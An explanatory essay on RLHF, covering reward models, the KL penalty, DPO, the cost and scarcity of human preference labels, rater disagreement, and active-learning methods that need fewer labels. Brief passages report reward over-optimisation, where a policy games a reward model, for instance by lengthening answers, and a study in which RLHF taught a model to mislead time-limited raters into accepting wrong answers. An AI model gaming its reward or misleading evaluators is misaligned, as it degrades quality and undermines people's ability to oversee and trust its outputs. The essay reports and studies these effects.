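# Human Feedback as the Bottleneck in RLHF, and Hybrid Methods That Need Fewer Human Labels

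## How human preferences train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's choices between alternative outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, but most readers can pick the better of two. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

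*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to work from 2011 in which an agent inferred its objective from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled the method up to large neural networks that played video games and moved simulated robots. It became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Developers now use RLHF alongside other techniques for refining a model after its initial training. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of these techniques developed around RLHF.

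### The stages, and where people come in

InstructGPT is a useful example because its developers published how much human data they used. They hired about 40 contractors, whose work enters the pipeline at two of its five stages.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A broad mass of internet text | Nothing beyond having written the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 prompts with model answers | Write the answers, and some of the prompts |
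| Collection of comparisons | (No training yet) | Rank 4 to 9 outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts |
| Reward-model training | The rankings | Nothing further |
| Policy optimisation | About 31,000 prompts without answers or rankings | Nothing during training |

Pretraining is unsupervised learning, which means that the training data are unlabelled. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. The model gains wide knowledge this way, but the training doesn't direct how it uses that knowledge. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want a model to know about the misconception but not to repeat it in half of its answers.

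In supervised fine-tuning, contractors write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them, which narrows the range of its outputs. From this point on, the literature calls the model being trained the "policy".

Next, a judge compares outputs. Each comparison yields a preference label, a record of which of two outputs for the same prompt the judge preferred. If the judge is a person, it is a human label. Ranking is an efficient way to collect labels, since a ranking of 4 outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36. At that rate, 33,000 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million labels. But these labels hold less human information than the same number of independent judgments would, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent, the model overfit in a single pass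 over the data, meaning it learned quirks of the sample that don't carry over to new cases. They had to keep each ranking's pairs together in one training step.

The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so the data reflected their preferences as well as the contractors'. Labellers then judged the finished models.

### From choices to scores

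The reward model is what turns the labels into something a machine can train against. Developers usually start it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and replace the last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. People never supply such numbers, only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

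P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If output A scores 1 point more than output B, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle.

Training then adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each label the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

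loss = −log P(preferred output beats rejected output) = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred))

and the algorithm minimises its average over all labels. Suppose the reward model puts A ahead by 1 point. If the judge did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the judge chose B, it is 1.31, and the label pulls the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. A label that contradicts the current scores moves them more than one that confirms them. Adding 5 points to every score would change nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary; Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

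The formula is idealised because it implies that mistakes disappear as the gap grows, whereas an inattentive labeller sometimes chooses wrongly even in an obvious case. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) raise a more basic concern in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They acknowledge that the model has been successful in practice, but it was developed for contests between players, and they find it unclear why it should suit language-model outputs, most of which are compared with only a few others.

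In a test at InstructGPT's scale, reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller did, as measured by rates of agreement. The models matched the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers from the training group agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

### Optimising the policy

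In the last stage the policy produces an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards outputs that score well. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how far each update can move the policy. No person takes part. The aim is to make the following quantity as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

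Here x is a prompt, y is the current policy π's output for it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The fraction is the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π_ref, a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. If training has made an output ten times more likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and with an illustrative β of 0.1 the output loses 0.23 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which is why the term is called the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

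The main version of InstructGPT added another term to the training objective to reward the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Without this term, the model got worse at several public language benchmarks, so even this stage relied partly on unlabelled text.

The KL penalty exists because the reward model is only reliable on outputs like those that people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of answer length. A reward model may learn that longer answers tend to win, and a policy trained hard enough against it will then produce longer and longer answers, including lengths that no labeller saw. This is called over-optimisation, which means training a policy so hard against a reward model that the score rises while true quality falls.

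Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Doing so with people would have taken a great many labels, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judge. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from subsets of those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The "true" score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Where the policy simply generated n outputs and kept the one with the highest predicted score, the curve followed

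true score = d (α − βd)

with d the square root of the KL divergence and α and β constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). That is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β, and any optimisation beyond the peak makes outputs worse. The KL penalty turned out to be a blunt remedy. In their runs it acted much like stopping early, and at a given distance from the start it bought no extra true quality, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

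A policy can safely move further from its starting point when the reward model is trained on more labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of labels. Their experiments, which again used a model in place of human judges, support this logarithmic relationship.

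The other remedy is to collect on-policy data, which are labelled outputs from the current policy or a closely related version of it. PPO constantly generates new outputs using only computation, but getting human labels for them means going back to the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues note that the comparison and optimisation stages can alternate indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO.

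### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this gives the reward of an output as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. That quantity cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. DPO therefore replaces the scores in the reward-model loss with these scaled log ratios and adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. It gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders more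 wrongly. Training involves no reinforcement learning and no generation of outputs, and in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters DPO did as well as PPO or better. DPO simplifies the computation but does not by itself reduce the number of human labels needed. Because it usually runs on a fixed set of comparisons, those labels seldom stay on-policy for long.

### The reward model as a labour-saving device

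The reward model, which some methods drop, was originally meant to save human effort. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks with no programmed score. A person could reward the agent directly as it acts, but these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone could watch.

Their solution ran three processes at once: the agent acted and learned from predicted rewards, a person compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the reward model was refitted repeatedly to the choices so far. For each pair, the person marked the better clip, a tie, or "can't tell". On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned substantially on most of them, but with human labels it never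 got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, so an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no reward function, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Each Atari clip covered 25 time steps, so 5,500 labelled pairs of clips covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half of one percent of the 50 million for which the agent trained. The agent learned from the rest using the reward model's scores. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this division as a form of semi-supervised learning, which trains on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled one.

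However, the labels could not all be collected at the start of training. In a variant where the reward model learned only from early comparisons (with labels derived from the games' real scores), some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and volleyed endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. The experiment is early evidence for collecting labels on-policy, and it suggests a limit on how much training a fixed set of human judgements can support.

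Christiano and colleagues thought that further savings on human labels would soon stop mattering, since an Atari run already cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. That was reasonable for two-second clips, but it is much less clear that it holds for essays and computer programs, which take more time and skill to judge.

RLHF on language models similarly devotes most of its computation to pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3's pretraining used 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a thousand trillion operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model used 4.9 and reinforcement learning used 60, so pretraining on unlabelled text took about 98% of the total. Yet labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and people who had produced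 none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Unsupervised pretraining had supplied most of the ability, and a small amount of human preference data selected which parts of it to use. RLHF has therefore combined unsupervised pretraining with human feedback since its first use on language models. The dispute is over whether, and how far, unlabelled data and other models can also take over part of the selecting.

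## Why human labels are the bottleneck

A shortage of human labels can take several forms. Labels may cost too much, or arrive too slowly for a model that changes every week. Too few people may be qualified to give them. Qualified people may disagree, so that each label provides less information. On some tasks, nobody the developer can hire can tell which output is better. More money solves the problem of cost, but it helps much less when no rater can judge the outputs.

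*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys what can go wrong with RLHF. It separates tractable problems, which developers could fix while still using RLHF, from fundamental ones, which call for some other method or safeguard. Mistakes that raters make through haste or inattention are tractable. The fundamental problems include the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback, people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks well, and the fact that outputs can mislead them. Another is that forms of feedback trade speed against information. A choice between two outputs takes little time but carries at most one bit of information, while a written critique carries much more but takes longer to produce.

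### How many labels developers used

Four papers document how RLHF on language models grew. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts, and InstructGPT extended the approach to general instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons of replies from Anthropic's early assistants. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta trained the chat version of its openly released model.

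| Work | What people compared | Human preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to varied instructions | About 33,000 rankings, or 200,000 to 1.2 million overlapping pairs |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Replies in conversation | About 160,000 |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Replies in conversation | About 1.4 million |

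The largest count is about 22 times the smallest, excluding InstructGPT, whose overlapping pairs aren't comparable with the rest. Tasks had become broader, and developers kept collecting labels on newer versions of their models. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the mix of human and machine labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

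### Buying labels

Lambert also gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches for six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, including what to do with awkward cases. They spend the early weeks narrowing down the goals and the method, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches for poor quality. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, which can easily happen to a first-time team, the deliveries continue anyway and the team pays for comparisons of outputs from models it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that never went into a final model.

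The price of a label depends mostly on whose time it takes. Each of the 5,500 labels behind one of Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents cost less than a cent. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026) reports that experts now earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour for training AI models. Suppose a specialist earns $150 an hour and needs 20 minutes to compare two long answers. Each label then costs $50, and 5,500 labels cost $275,000 before the vendor's share. At Mercor, a large vendor, contractors receive 60–70% of the bill, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. At that rate the buyer would pay roughly $390,000 to $460,000 in total.

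Even teams that can afford human labels may have to wait for them. Lambert reports that vendors are short of people they can organise and favour customers with large budgets or influential names. Teams have to book work in high-demand fields such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone it. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many teams new to RLHF avoid these problems by using AI feedback (preference labels or scores from a separate language model) or a reward model that someone else has trained.

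This scarcity is surprising given how many people want the work. Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody says its network has more than five million experts (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*), and the company claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to the news site bianet. A communications specialist told bianet that the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed per task while the workforce tripled. She went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks. Hers is a single account, but it is consistent with Lambert's if even a large pool of applicants can contain too few people who have the right expertise, know the particular instructions and are free in the week they are needed.

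### Why labels go stale

Preference labels become less useful as the policy changes. Early in training, a typical comparison might pair an answer that addresses the question with one that ignores it, which teaches the reward model to value relevance. After some optimisation, nearly all the policy's answers are relevant. The better of two answers may then be the one that gets a date right, and the old labels contain little information about that.

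Old labels aren't enough by themselves, so a reward model also needs on-policy labels, which are collected on the current policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labellers and retraining on everything collected so far. The batches mixed summaries from the current policy, earlier models and people. Touvron and colleagues collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, and explain that a reward model quickly loses accuracy if it isn't trained on the new policy's outputs.

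The cost of labeling therefore recurs. If one round takes n labels at price c, then k rounds cost k·n·c, and a new generation of models may need another series of rounds. Developers can't buy the labels in advance, because the outputs to be compared don't exist yet. Public collections of labels on other companies' models are an imperfect substitute, since different models write differently, and Lambert reports research showing that labels on a model's own family matter for effective RLHF. He also notes that this restriction doesn't apply to the written answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Developers can use a good human-written answer to train any model.

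Labels also go stale while they wait to be used, so if a developer can't feed a weekly batch into its training system when it arrives, the batch will be less useful by the time it can.

### What disagreement costs

Disagreement is common even in careful projects. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions and checked their work throughout. The labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. On the hardest pairs, agreement between labellers and researchers fell to about 65%. InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, reached 77.3%. Bai and colleagues supervised their raters less closely and found agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers.

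To see what 63% agreement costs, assume that every comparison has one right answer, that each rater finds it with probability p, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this equal to 0.63 gives p ≈ 0.755, so each rater is right about three times in four.

The loss of information is larger than that suggests. Suppose that answers which name a source are slightly better on the whole, so that the answer with a source is the better one in 55% of pairs. With perfect raters, the reward model would have to detect a lead of 5 percentage points over an even split. Raters who err 24.5% of the time shrink every such lead by a factor of 2p − 1, here 0.51, and the 5 points become 2.55. The number of labels needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. For the lead to stand two standard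 errors clear of chance takes 400 clean labels but about 1,540 noisy ones. Each noisy label is therefore worth 0.51² = 0.26 of a clean one, or about a quarter. The formula reduces to a convenient rule:

relative information = (2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1

| Agreement between two raters | Chance that each is right | Worth of a label, relative to a clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75.5% | 0.26 |
| 73% | 83.9% | 0.46 |
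| 77% | 86.7% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 0.80 |

The rule applies to weak signals, which take many labels to learn. On an evenly balanced question, a label from the 63% group supplies about 0.2 bits of information, compared with one bit from a clean label, which would settle the question.

Having several people judge the same pair gives a more reliable answer but uses more labels. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The independent-error model fits this result quite well, predicting about 78% if everyone is equally accurate. On the same assumptions, a three-person vote is worth 0.72 of a clean label, whereas single judgements on three different pairs are worth 1.32 in total. This favours having each rater judge a different pair, which is what Stiennon and colleagues usually did.

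The calculation doesn't hold when people want different things. If 75.5% of the public prefer answer A and 24.5% prefer B, two people chosen at random will also agree 63% of the time, though neither group has made a mistake. Gold reports that Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to help make a model funnier, but had difficulty because people find different things funny. Foody proposes recruiting people who understand the humour of particular places. Collecting more labels from a mixed group would measure the majority's taste more precisely, but wouldn't show that one joke is correct. One way to tell noise from taste is to give the same people the same pairs again, because someone who keeps making the same unpopular choice probably prefers that answer.

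Agreement can also make raters look more accurate than they are. If most of them prefer long answers, or answers that flatter the user's opinions, they will agree on the same mistakes. This violates the independence assumption, so a vote among them would make the error look more certain instead of correcting it.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that reward models were more accurate when their training data included pairs with a range of annotator agreement. Using Stiennon and colleagues' data, it tested sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the most agreement, those with the least, a balanced range, and a random sample. A likely reason for the result is that unanimous pairs tend to be easy, so they don't teach a reward model to make finer distinctions.

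### Tasks that raters cannot judge

An even split among raters may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a serious fault which most raters miss. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this ambiguity mathematically. In the simplest version, the log-odds of choosing output A over output B equal the true difference in value multiplied by an attention factor β. A small β pushes choices towards 50–50 even if the true difference is large. The information in a label falls with the square of β, the same square law as in the calculation above. Standard Bradley-Terry training has no such factor, so it treats a fault that raters rarely notice as one that hardly matters.

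Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 55% of the time and A to C 55% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They prefer B to C 80% of the time, because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, Bradley-Terry scores follow the total number of wins, so B (45% + 80%) ranks above A (55% + 55%). These numbers are illustrative, but Xing proves that the reversal can occur and that more labels of the same kind don't remove it. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares language models, he found larger cyclic patterns than chance would produce, which no single score per model can represent. This agrees with his theory, although differences in taste could also produce cycles.

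In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave human raters limited time to judge answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model more convincing to these raters without making it better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task. The policy gains reward whenever a rater misses an error, so optimisation tends to produce errors that are harder for raters to catch.

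Raters give better labels when they have expertise and time. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works with Mercor, told Gold that she steps in when a medical answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, which many lay readers wouldn't notice. But the client in bianet's account cut the time per task. If halving the time halves a rater's attention, Xing's square law implies that each label carries a quarter of the information, which cancels the saving. Xing similarly concludes that choosing comparisons more cleverly can't make up for raters' lack of attention.

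### What the money buys in 2026

Vendors' accounts show how much developers will pay for human expertise. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, based on financial documents, that Mercor grossed $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. By November, Foody was claiming gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Most of this goes to the workers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of a little over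 $130 each. Gold reports that the analyst firm PitchBook estimates the whole industry is worth at least $17 billion.

One vendor's growth may come partly at its rivals' expense, and the revenue covers much more than preference labels. Gold says Mercor's experts work with colleagues to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and then grade the model's responses against it. A written criterion can apply to many outputs, while a preference label covers a single pair. Foody's announcement of the company's latest funding emphasizes evaluations and practice environments, simulated workplaces where a model attempts whole tasks. Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Lambert sees a similar shift among developers, whose other main uses for human data are now writing prompts and producing tasks at the edge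 of what models can do.

Training for mathematics and programming has moved furthest from preference labels. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. Lambert describes how such checks can even generate preference pairs, with a correct answer as the preferred output and an incorrect one as the rejected output. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, learned largely from such checks. These checks remain useful as the policy changes because a program can check each new output.

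Automatic checks haven't ended the demand for human experts in mathematics and programming. Software engineers are the experts Mercor hires most, ahead of specialists in finance, medicine and law, and Lambert names mathematics and programming among the fields where labelling capacity is hardest to book. People still have to devise problems that the model can't already solve and write tests that wrong solutions will fail. Tests also don't measure many qualities of software, such as whether another programmer could maintain the code.

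Human labels can still be a bottleneck even though the industry buys them on a large scale, since companies often pay most for whatever is holding them back. Foody argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He has an interest in saying so, but the revenue reported by The Information is consistent with his claim. That revenue doesn't show that the extra spending improves models in proportion, or that preference labels are what the buyers lack.

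The largest developers are probably now limited less by the price of ordinary comparisons than by the difficulty of getting reliable judgements on hard tasks from the right people in time to help the current model. Llama 2 already had more than a million ordinary comparisons in 2023. Smaller teams are still constrained by price as well, and vendors serve bigger customers before them. Expert judgement is therefore more of a bottleneck than preference labels in general, and human labels are least of a bottleneck where a program can check the answer.

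## Keeping human labels and choosing them better

If expert judgement is scarce, a developer can keep people as the judges and ask them fewer, better questions. RLHF aims at what people prefer. People are the authority on their own preferences, and a machine judge can only predict them. If its predictions contain a systematic error, the policy learns that error, and the developer will probably have to ask people again to detect it.

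Many labels also improve the reward model very little. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. Two of the model's sixteen answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing them would waste a rater's time. In other pairs, one answer is so clearly better that the reward model already predicts the rater's choice with 97% confidence, and a label then supplies at most 0.19 bits of information on average. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each. If half of that time is spent on pairs like these, better selection would save two years.

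A label doesn't always record a preference, which weakens the premise about authority. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A developer therefore has to choose annotators as carefully as the pairs they label. Machine judges don't avoid this problem, because they learn from the same kind of labels.

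### What makes a comparison informative

Active learning means choosing which items to have labelled by how much the model should learn from their labels. For comparisons, the obvious rule is to choose pairs where the reward model predicts an even split, but that prediction can have two causes. The model may have been trained on too few similar pairs, in which case a label would reduce its uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty. Or people may be split because the answers are equally good or tastes differ. More labels don't remove this second kind, called aleatoric uncertainty.

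An ensemble helps to tell these apart. The developer trains several reward models, or several output networks ("heads") on top of one model, from different random starting points. They all fit the labels collected so far, but they can differ on new pairs. Suppose half the heads give answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, yet a single label would count heavily against half of the heads. If every head predicts 50%, the average is the same and the label can't distinguish between them. The expected information about which head is right is

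information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each head's prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a choice with probability p. The first case gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the second gives zero. The variance of the predictions across heads is simpler to compute and ranks the two cases the same way, at 0.16 and 0.

Christiano and colleagues used this kind of rule in 2017. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called the rule a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection. They wanted to measure how much a label would help the agent, which disagreement doesn't capture. The models may disagree about which of two terrible answers is worse, but a label that settles the question is of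 little use if the policy will never produce either.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that avoids this waste, called double Thompson sampling. It picks one head at random and takes that head's highest-scoring answer out of 100 candidates, then draws other heads until one favours a different answer. Both answers then have some chance of being the best available. With simulated raters, the rule needed fewer labels to reach a given performance than choosing the pair with maximum variance.

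Kaufmann and colleagues warn that selecting comparisons only for informativeness can produce ones that are hard for people to judge. The formula above partly guards against this, because its second term penalises pairs where either option would be about equally likely to be chosen, whichever head is right. In the user study in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which used robotics and driving tasks, participants found questions chosen by information gain easier than those chosen by volume removal. Volume removal is an older rule that tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible.

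### Google DeepMind's method

Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, combined disagreement-based selection with online collection, meaning that the policy keeps learning while the labels come in. They started from a version of Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt.
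2. For every pair, each of 100 reward heads predicts the chance that a judge would prefer the first answer.
3. The algorithm sends the pair with the greatest variance across heads to the judge, one pair for each prompt.
4. The 64 choices update the main reward model and then each of the heads.
5. The policy trains on the judged pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to the same prompts. It then trains on 64 further prompts using the reward model's scores alone.

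The next round starts from the updated policy, so the labels stay on-policy. Each head contains a small random network that stays fixed during training, which keeps the heads from all converging on the same predictions where labels are few. The extra networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

In the fifth step, the algorithm takes an answer Y and a rival Y′ and changes the probability of Y in proportion to

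p(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where p is the reward model's prediction and ε is a small positive constant, which the researchers call an "affirmative nudge". Each pair enters in both orders. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, the better answer gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15, so training reinforces good answers more than it suppresses bad ones. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. A plausible reason for the collapse is that making a bad answer less likely makes everything else more likely, including text that no judge has ever seen.

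The baseline was offline RLHF, which collects every label on the starting model's answers, trains a reward model on them and then optimises the policy. The researchers measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the baseline trained with 200,000. They used the baseline's best checkpoint, so a late decline in training doesn't explain the gap.

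Only part of the tenfold gain comes from selection. The researchers also tried periodic RLHF, which retrains on fresh answers after every 25,600 labels, and online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs. Both beat the offline baseline. Periodic RLHF is closer to what large developers do, as with Llama 2, so they already have some of the gain and would reduce the number of labels they need by less than tenfold if they switched.

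### What the simulated judge leaves out

The "human" choices for these pairs came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and picked one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the policy, which makes its choices complex. But its choices follow a single score for each answer, and its mistakes depend only on the gap between the two scores. It doesn't get tired or overlook a fault because an answer is long, as people can. The same simulator graded the finished policies, so the win rates measure how well each policy learned the simulator's preferences, including any errors in them.

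Christiano and colleagues compared human and simulated labels. On their robotics tasks, human labels were half as efficient as simulated ones at worst and equally efficient at best. If this loss were the same for selected and random pairs, the tenfold gain would not change. The gain shrinks if people find the selected pairs harder to judge than random ones. By the rule from the previous section, a label's relative worth is 2 × agreement − 1. If raters agree on 73% of random pairs but only 63% of selected ones, a random label is worth 0.46 and a selected one 0.26, so the tenfold gain falls to 5.7. With 55% agreement on the selected pairs, it falls to 2.2. These estimates are rough because the simulator's choices already contain some noise.

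Contested pairs are common enough to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, on 24% of the pairs in one human-labelled dataset and about 39% in another. A selection algorithm can try to avoid such pairs. *AERO* (2026) filters out those for which the individual heads predict a nearly even split, on the grounds that these comparisons are inherently ambiguous.

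Raters may also split evenly because most of them miss a serious fault, and the filter, which is trained on their choices, could discard those pairs. Xing suggests recording how long raters take to choose, to help tell such cases from real ties. He analysed an experiment in which 25 people compared the tilt of bars, and found that response times carried 0.035 bits per trial about the size of the difference, while the choices carried almost none. That is a small amount of information, and it comes from a visual task, but annotation platforms could record response times at almost no cost.

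The simulator also returns labels immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels at 64 per round takes about 313 rounds, whereas the vendors Lambert describes deliver only one batch a week.

### Projecting the gain to a million labels

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels their method would match offline RLHF on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this figure they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

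w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels and a is the number at which the curve crosses a 50% win rate. The exponent b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink, since ten times as many labels divide the loss rate by 10^b. The offline baseline has its own constants, a′ and b′. To find the number of labels n′ that it needs for the same win rate, set the two curves equal:

(n/a)^(−b) = (n′/a′)^(−b′)

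n′ = a′ (n/a)^(b/b′)

The gain n′/n is therefore proportional to n^(b/b′ − 1), so it is constant if the exponents are equal and grows with n only if b > b′. If the gain is exactly 10 at 20,000 labels, then at a million labels, which is 50 times as many, it is 10 × 50^(b/b′ − 1).

The table uses invented numbers to show how sensitive this is. The baseline's exponent varies, b stays at 0.20, and the baseline is assumed to reach a 70% win rate at 200,000 labels.

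| Baseline exponent b′ | Baseline win rate at 100,000 labels | Projected gain at a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 65.5% | 10 |
| 0.15 | 66.7% | 37 |
| 0.12 | 67.4% | 136 |
| 0.10 | 67.8% | 500 |
| 0.08 | 68.3% | 3,536 |

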